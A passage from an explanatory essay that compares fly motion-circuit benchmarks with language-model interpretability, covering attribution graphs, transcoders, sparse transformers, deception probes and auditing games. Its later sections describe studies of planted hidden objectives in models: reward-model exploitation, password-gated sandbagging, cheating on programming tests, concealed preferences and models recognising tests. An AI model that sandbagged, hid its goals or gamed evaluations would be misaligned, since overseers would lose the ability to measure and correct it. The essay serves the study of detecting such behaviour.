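For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at the earlier "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' scores. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

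Like a correlator, an attention head multiplies signals from two places to compute a score. But a correlator always compares the same two points, whereas a head can compare any token with any earlier one. If each of two tokens has 100 active features, one head's score for that pair contains 10,000 products. Tokens also compete for attention, so the score only partly explains why a head attended to a token. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important reasons a head ignored the other tokens.

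### Long chains and shortcuts

A T4 cell becomes direction-selective by combining a handful of inputs on its own dendrite, whereas a language model often needs to reach intermediate conclusions before it can answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas on the way to that answer. When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

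"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports direct connections from Dallas features to Austin, alongside the two-step route through Texas. Almost every prompt investigated in the paper involved several mechanisms in parallel. A method that reported only one route could describe that route correctly and still miss much of the computation.

A cross-layer transcoder can hide intermediate steps because its features can write to later layers as well as their own. Suppose a model turns Dallas into Texas in one layer and Texas into Austin in the next. An accurate transcoder would use one feature for each step. But a single Dallas feature could write "Texas" to one layer and "Austin" to the next, and reproduce both layers' outputs perfectly.

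Training can even penalise this mistake less than the accurate solution. To limit the number of active features, Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature by $\tanh(c\,\lVert w\rVert\,a)$, where $a$ is its activity, $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of its combined output weights and $c$ is a constant. If the quantity inside the tanh is 1 for each of the two accurate features, their total penalty is $2\tanh(1)\approx1.52$. The single feature writes both outputs, so its combined output weights are $\sqrt2$ times as long, and its penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt2)\approx0.89$.

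*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of error in a toy network whose mechanism is known and gives preliminary evidence of it in real language models. In the Dallas example, an intervention that replaces Texas with California would expose the error, because the real model's answer changes while the single-feature version would still output "Austin".

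Small errors also grow over a long chain of steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the original model and in their simplified version of it, then compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Testing a method on a motion circuit with only a few steps would reveal little of this problem.

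### Heads that compensate

Ablation is easiest to interpret if the rest of the network works as it did before, and attention makes this less likely. Suppose one head adds 10 units of support for the right answer. When a researcher disables it, a later head attends to different tokens and adds 6 units that it didn't add before, so the measured effect is 4 units. If the researcher freezes the later head's attention, the measured effect is 10 units.

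Both measurements are correct. The model loses 4 units of support when the head fails, but the head contributes 10 units when the model is intact. An answer key has to specify whether it records the loss or the contribution.

The Aunt Sally experiment provides some evidence of this. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to remove the behaviour. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads were compensating but leave a detailed test for future work.

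Flyvis has backups too, since two of its models still passed Dhawan's eight-video test without the output of T4 and T5. An ablation can change its neurons' activity but not its synapse strengths. A motion benchmark could therefore test whether a method works despite redundancy, but not whether it works when attention heads redirect their attention after an ablation.

### How much do attribution graphs cover?

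Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this success rate is hard to quantify, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. Even their successful case studies describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Other measurements show how much the simplified models leave out. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer language model with transcoder features. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy predictions by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%.

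In a graph for a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which make the output exact but are unexplained. These nodes are most of a problem on unusual prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though these can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model tries to answer, a researcher has to notice that these features are off. Similarly, in the fly, a bright edge excites T4 more effectively once it has switched off Mi9. But a researcher can find Mi9 on a short list of T4's inputs, whereas finding the relevant inactive features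 in the transcoder means searching tens of millions of them.

Kamath and colleagues' method explains some of the earlier failures. For example, they used it on a multiple-choice question to show that certain heads respond to features marking the correct answer. They present these case studies as first attempts. The studies are useful progress, but they don't measure how far the success rate has risen above a quarter.

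### How many interventions would a full answer need?

Testing a language model as exhaustively as Dhawan tested flyvis would take far more interventions. The number depends on whether the researcher wants to explain one prompt or the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, or about 4,700 for a 20-token prompt.

| Units tested | Single interventions | Pairs |
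|---|---|---|
| Connection classes in flyvis | 604 | 182,106 |
| Active features on one 20-token prompt | About 4,700 | About 11 million |
| All features in the Haiku transcoder | 30 million | About 450 trillion |
| All features in a current large model, if it needs ten times as many | 300 million | About 45 quadrillion |

The factor of ten in the last row is a guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model in 2024, and 30 million features did not fully describe it, so a current large model probably needs many more.

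Testing every active feature on one short prompt is feasible, but the results may not apply to other prompts. Dhawan made 24 measurements for each connection class in each model. The same design would take 7.2 billion measurements for 300 million features. At ten measurements per second, this would take one machine about 23 years, though a large company could divide the work among many machines. Testing each pair of features once at the same speed would take one machine about 140 million years.

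These numbers cover features, not the connections between them, and an attribution graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt.

### Giving a language model sparse wiring

Researchers can also make the language model more like a motion circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

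Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target level of performance when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activity. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with similar language ability. Removing a circuit from the intact model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

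The circuit for closing a piece of quoted text has nine connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the current position, so the model produces the matching mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. In a simplified version, the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, so the model will probably mistake it for a flat list.

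Gao and colleagues found that their model does make this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size or ablation score, because the explanation predicted a failure on new inputs. This is similar to predicting that a correlator will respond in the wrong direction to a very fine grating.

Other circuits were less tidy. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and supporting parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. Some concepts are still spread over several units. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

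The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build or fully interpret the most capable models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activity, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This preliminary result suggests that the two models share a usable representation, but it doesn't show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

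For testing interpretability methods, weight-sparse transformers are an intermediate case between flyvis and ordinary language models. They have attention and learn from real code, and some of their circuits are small enough to check by hand. But Gao and colleagues found those circuits with their own interpretability method, so independent evidence, such as the bracket prediction, would be needed before using them as ground truth in a benchmark.

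### The choice of ablation still matters

In language models, as in flyvis, a circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies of language-model circuits and found that no two used exactly the same procedure. The studies differed in the size of the units, whether they ablated units or connections, which replacement values they used and which tokens they changed.

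Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the GPT-2 circuit that names the recipient of a gift. The circuit originally scored 87%, with whole units ablated at selected tokens. Ablating connections instead of units raised the score substantially, and ablating at every token lowered it. The original hypothesis specified both connections and tokens, and the version closest to it had a median score well above 100%.

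As with the background currents in flyvis, the replacement values affect what the circuit has to do. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to select the name. If the replacement values are zeros, the circuit also has to compute that a name is needed.

Later research suggests this problem is still unsolved. Geng and colleagues' 2026 comparison, described in the first section, showed that the choice of replacement values can change which of two circuits seems better. Kamath and colleagues' experiment showed that researchers must also choose whether to let the other heads adjust, because this changes the size of an effect. Gao and colleagues used average activity to find their circuits but call this an imperfect test. They think full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activity with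 values from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Miller and colleagues note that a thorough version can be impractical because the number of paths to test grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### The case for starting with early vision

Early vision is still a reasonable first test despite the structural differences, because some mistakes, such as missing a backup, don't depend on those differences and are much harder to notice in a language model. Simple tests can be useful: a toy network with a known mechanism was enough to demonstrate the flaw in cross-layer transcoders.

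Ameisen and colleagues similarly found that they had mislabelled many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features when they relied on examples of text. They discovered the errors by charting how each feature responded to every sum in the range they studied, which was possible because addition is so regular. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be even less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal. As with addition, an experimenter studying motion can check a unit's label systematically, using gratings of every direction and many speeds.

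*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes building models of sensory systems such as vision and reverse-engineering them with mechanistic interpretability. The aim is to make AI more robust rather than to validate the interpretability methods, but the same models could also be used for validation if researchers had independent evidence about the mechanism.

Early vision is therefore adequate for finding mistakes that don't depend on attention, learned features or long chains of reasoning. Researchers could extend it to cover some of these by building a small transformer that takes video as input and calculates the correlator's products in its attention scores, then mixing its units so that no neuron corresponds to a single signal. The correct answer would still be known mathematically, although the designers would have to account for attention turning scores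 into positive weights that add up to one. Such a network would test whether a method can handle attention and find features spread across neurons, but it would be far too small to test how errors build up over the many layers of a large model.

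## Can deception or a hidden goal have an answer key?

Language models and motion circuits differ in structure, and researchers also look for different things in them. An experimenter can measure the direction of motion in a video without looking at the network, but to tell whether a model is deceiving someone, researchers have to infer what it believes and intends. Parts of the problem can still have an answer key, such as whether a particular password changes how well a model performs.

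### Measured and attributed variables

An experimenter knows which way a grating drifts because she wrote the program that draws it. She can play the same frames in reverse order, which reverses the motion but leaves the contrast, wavelength and speed unchanged. If a unit's average response changes, the change in direction must be the cause. Direction also varies continuously, so an explanation of a unit has to predict how its response varies with direction.

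Even motion can be ambiguous, as in reverse-phi, but the experimenter can compute both the bars' steps and the motion energy from the pixels, then choose which one to score against.

Suppose an AI assistant tells a user, "The backup finished," when the backup failed. The assistant may have read the error message and said this to hide it. It may never have seen the error message, it may be writing dialogue for a play, or training may have taught it to end every report with that sentence. The sentence is false in all four cases, but only the first is clearly deception.

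A matched pair of inputs is hard to build because changing the assistant's belief usually means changing the text. A researcher could show the assistant an error message in one version and leave it out of the other, but a probe that distinguishes the two versions may have detected only the message's words.

Goals raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to fetch a red box that always stands by the left wall during training. "Fetch the red box" and "go to the left wall" both explain everything it does. Moving the box would distinguish between these two goals, but it wouldn't rule out every other goal that fits the robot's behavior. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of candidate goals.

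A model's awareness of being tested is also hard to isolate. Making a test prompt more realistic usually changes its details and length too, and asking the model whether it is being tested may suggest to it that it is.

| Variable | What researchers can measure | What they have to attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Direction and speed in the video | Nothing |
| Deception | Whether a statement is false | Whether the model believes it is false and means to mislead |
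| Hidden goal | What training rewarded and what the model does | What the model is trying to achieve |
| Awareness of being tested | Whether the prompt comes from a test | Whether the model treats it as a test |

### Why deception is hard to label

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main obstacle to better deception detectors is the lack of examples with trustworthy labels. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome.

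One problem is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers have to change what the audience seems to know and see whether the behaviour changes. Without this check, they might validate a deception detector on reflexes and then rely on it to detect strategic deception.

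Role-play also makes deception hard to label. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that the documents are secure, but it describes its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real.

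Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they were likely to see MASK's prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts, but rarely guessed this for the real ones. This is some evidence that models can recognise tests, although Smith and colleagues warn that asking about realism may itself make a model think about it.

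A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, that claim was a sincere mistake. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity.

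An identifiability problem underlies all these cases. We can often infer an agent's beliefs, goals or actions if we know the other two. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. If it gives a wrong answer about chemistry, it may know the right answer and want to mislead the user, or it may be mistaken and want to help.

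Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. A detector could look for statements that the model believes are false, which requires establishing what the model believes but not what it intends. Researchers could also label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive, but this would miss deception that the model doesn't write down. Agents that use software tools offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their words, though a confused agent can still look like a deceptive one. Smith and colleagues conclude that none of these approaches fully solves the problems, but they do not think the problems are insurmountable.

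### What deception probes detect

Many deception detectors are linear probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researcher tells a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then gives it the same unfinished fact in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the...". The probe is trained to predict, from the model's activity, which instruction the model received. Because the fact breaks off before the important word, the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true.

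This pair is well matched, much like a grating and its reversal. But the two differ in an instruction, so the researcher still has to argue that responding to that instruction has something in common with deceiving a user.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, varying the instructions, the training facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe read. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer for 2.7%. The result for instructions was almost the same in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. What a probe detects therefore seems to depend heavily on how the researcher describes dishonesty.

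The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. The best single alternative raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each set raised it to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues chose those probes after seeing their scores on the same sets, so 0.797 is an upper limit. On one part of MASK, the original probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, because it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

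Probes trained and tested on examples from the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So the two labels are easy to distinguish within one set, but the cue a probe learns may not work elsewhere. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) similarly describes probes that score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but become fragile when the type of text changes.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification by agents using tools. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns were flagged, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Even at the 2% setting, a long conversation is likely to include false alarms fairly often: if the errors were independent, 20 neutral turns would have a 33% chance of producing at least one.

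The agent in this test was Gemini, but the probe read the activity of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal state. It detected something in the transcripts that matched the falsification labels. This could be useful for monitoring, but it does not measure Gemini's intent.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to make the labels more trustworthy. They examined seven existing families of models with trained-in hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 new models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One type believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. It can reveal the belief when it translates the user's "I went to the bakery" into French, by writing the feminine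 "allée" instead of "allé". On new tasks that depended on the user's gender, this type and the matching type that believes the user is male acted on the planted belief 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6.

The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing would score 0.5.

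| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Training may not explain the whole drop. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to keep the gender secret instead of training it to, the first and third detectors still did poorly. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so training is more likely to explain its lower score on the trained models.

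The alarm threshold is also part of the problem. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not on the trained models, with an AUROC of 0.75, but a threshold set on ordinary text didn't separate them. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' code set its threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

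A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the test favoured this detector because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They point out that such belief checks are circular. Researchers need a way to detect the lie before they can prove that a model secretly believes something, so their tests can include only lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

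### Games with a planted objective

The nearest substitute for a known motion circuit is a model that researchers have trained to have a known objective. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit reward models (the automatic scorers used in training) and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it. The teams had several tools, including sparse autoencoders, so their success doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. People also can't repeat the search once they know the objective.

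*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a more measurable answer key. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The study's sandbagging models performed worse unless the prompt contained a password, and had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The password gave no help with the questions, so a higher score showed that the model already had the ability. The auditors could not reliably tell these models from harmless ones. The study had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it doesn't establish a general detection rate. The password test also can't show whether a model underperformed as part of a strategy.

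*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as needed. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models are trained not to confess these behaviours. After each investigation, the agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if any matches the planted behaviour.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which generates varied passages for the model to continue. Tools that look inside the model raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 points in the groups trained more strongly not to confess.

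Sparse autoencoders rarely helped the agent, but in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised its successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, although some other tools reached 14 or 15. In a model that cheated on programming tests, they found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent failed to guess that the model cheated. A tool can therefore find evidence and still score low because the agent didn't understand it.

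The answer key covers only what the model does, not its algorithm or components, so an agent can win by guessing "flattery" without knowing which components produce it. The key may also be incomplete, because the original model may have had other problems. An agent that found one of these would be right about the model but get no credit.

### Are planted goals too easy to find?

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give good reason to doubt that planted behaviours resemble those that arise in ordinary training. They studied 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow subject. They ran each model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the change in its activity at each of the first few tokens:

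$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the activity at token $j$ before or after the extra training, and $x_i$ is one of the $n$ texts. Changes that vary from text to text tend to cancel out, so the average shows what the training changed across all the texts. In a model trained on false facts about baking, this average was associated with words such as "culinary", although the $n$ texts had nothing to do with baking.

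An AI agent with access to these averages identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the model. This is probably because every training example was about the same subject, so the model could improve by always favouring that subject. A goal that developed gradually during varied training might not leave a trace in the averages. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model also learned the planted behaviour less well.

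Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to train models to have three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food. The most realistic method built the habit into one stage of the model's original training. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, because a stronger habit might be easier to find.

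One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. It identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% in models trained by the most realistic method. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the test harder. Across eight comparisons, it lowered the oracle's score substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

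These models had only about a billion parameters and their habits were simple, so the percentages may not apply to a large model with a complex goal. But the comparison shows that a method's score on a planted behaviour depends heavily on how researchers planted it.

Both groups that built these test suites recommend using models made in many different ways. Szablewski and colleagues also say that the models in a benchmark should show the behaviour equally often, and that benchmarks should report how often each one does. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which training methods best represent future models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also proposes checking that a model keeps its general abilities. All six earlier projects in its comparison measured the planted behaviour, but none fully measured whether the model's activity still looked natural.

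These replies make the tests better, but they don't show that a goal a language model acquired naturally would look like any of the planted ones. Researchers can screen flyvis models against recordings from flies, but they have no comparable recording of such a goal. A capable model might also adapt to being inspected, which a motion circuit does not do.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether results from planted behaviours transfer to natural ones, and proposes testing explanations with counterfactual experiments on natural behaviour. These experiments let researchers check a prediction about what the model will do without first deciding what it intends.

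### Which parts could have a motion-like answer key?

A password is the simplest case. Researchers can add or remove it while keeping the question the same, then measure the change in performance. In a small model, they could also ablate each component and record which ones alter the password's effect. That would give them a table of measured effects like Dhawan's for flyvis, and they would also need to specify the replacement values and test for backup components.

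A planted variable could have an answer key too. Suppose researchers train two copies of a model on examples that differ only in whether the model should treat the user as male or female. To test a method's answer for where one copy stores this variable, they can change its value there and check whether "allée" becomes "allé" in the French translation while the rest stays the same. This test would not depend on whether the variable counts as a belief.

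A planted preference could vary continuously, as motion does. Researchers could train several copies of a purchasing assistant to favour one supplier unless its price is more than 5%, 10% or 20% above the cheapest offer. They could then vary only that price in the prompt and measure the price at which each copy switches supplier. To count as having found the preference, an interpretability method would have to predict how changing the relevant activity moves that switching price.

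None of these answer keys covers intent. The purchasing assistant might favour the supplier because it has learned a simple rule about prices, or because it has a broader aim that requires the supplier to stay in business. Researchers could test versions of the second explanation, for example by telling the assistant that the supplier is about to close. But the result would only show how the assistant responds to that news, and a more complicated rule could produce the same response.
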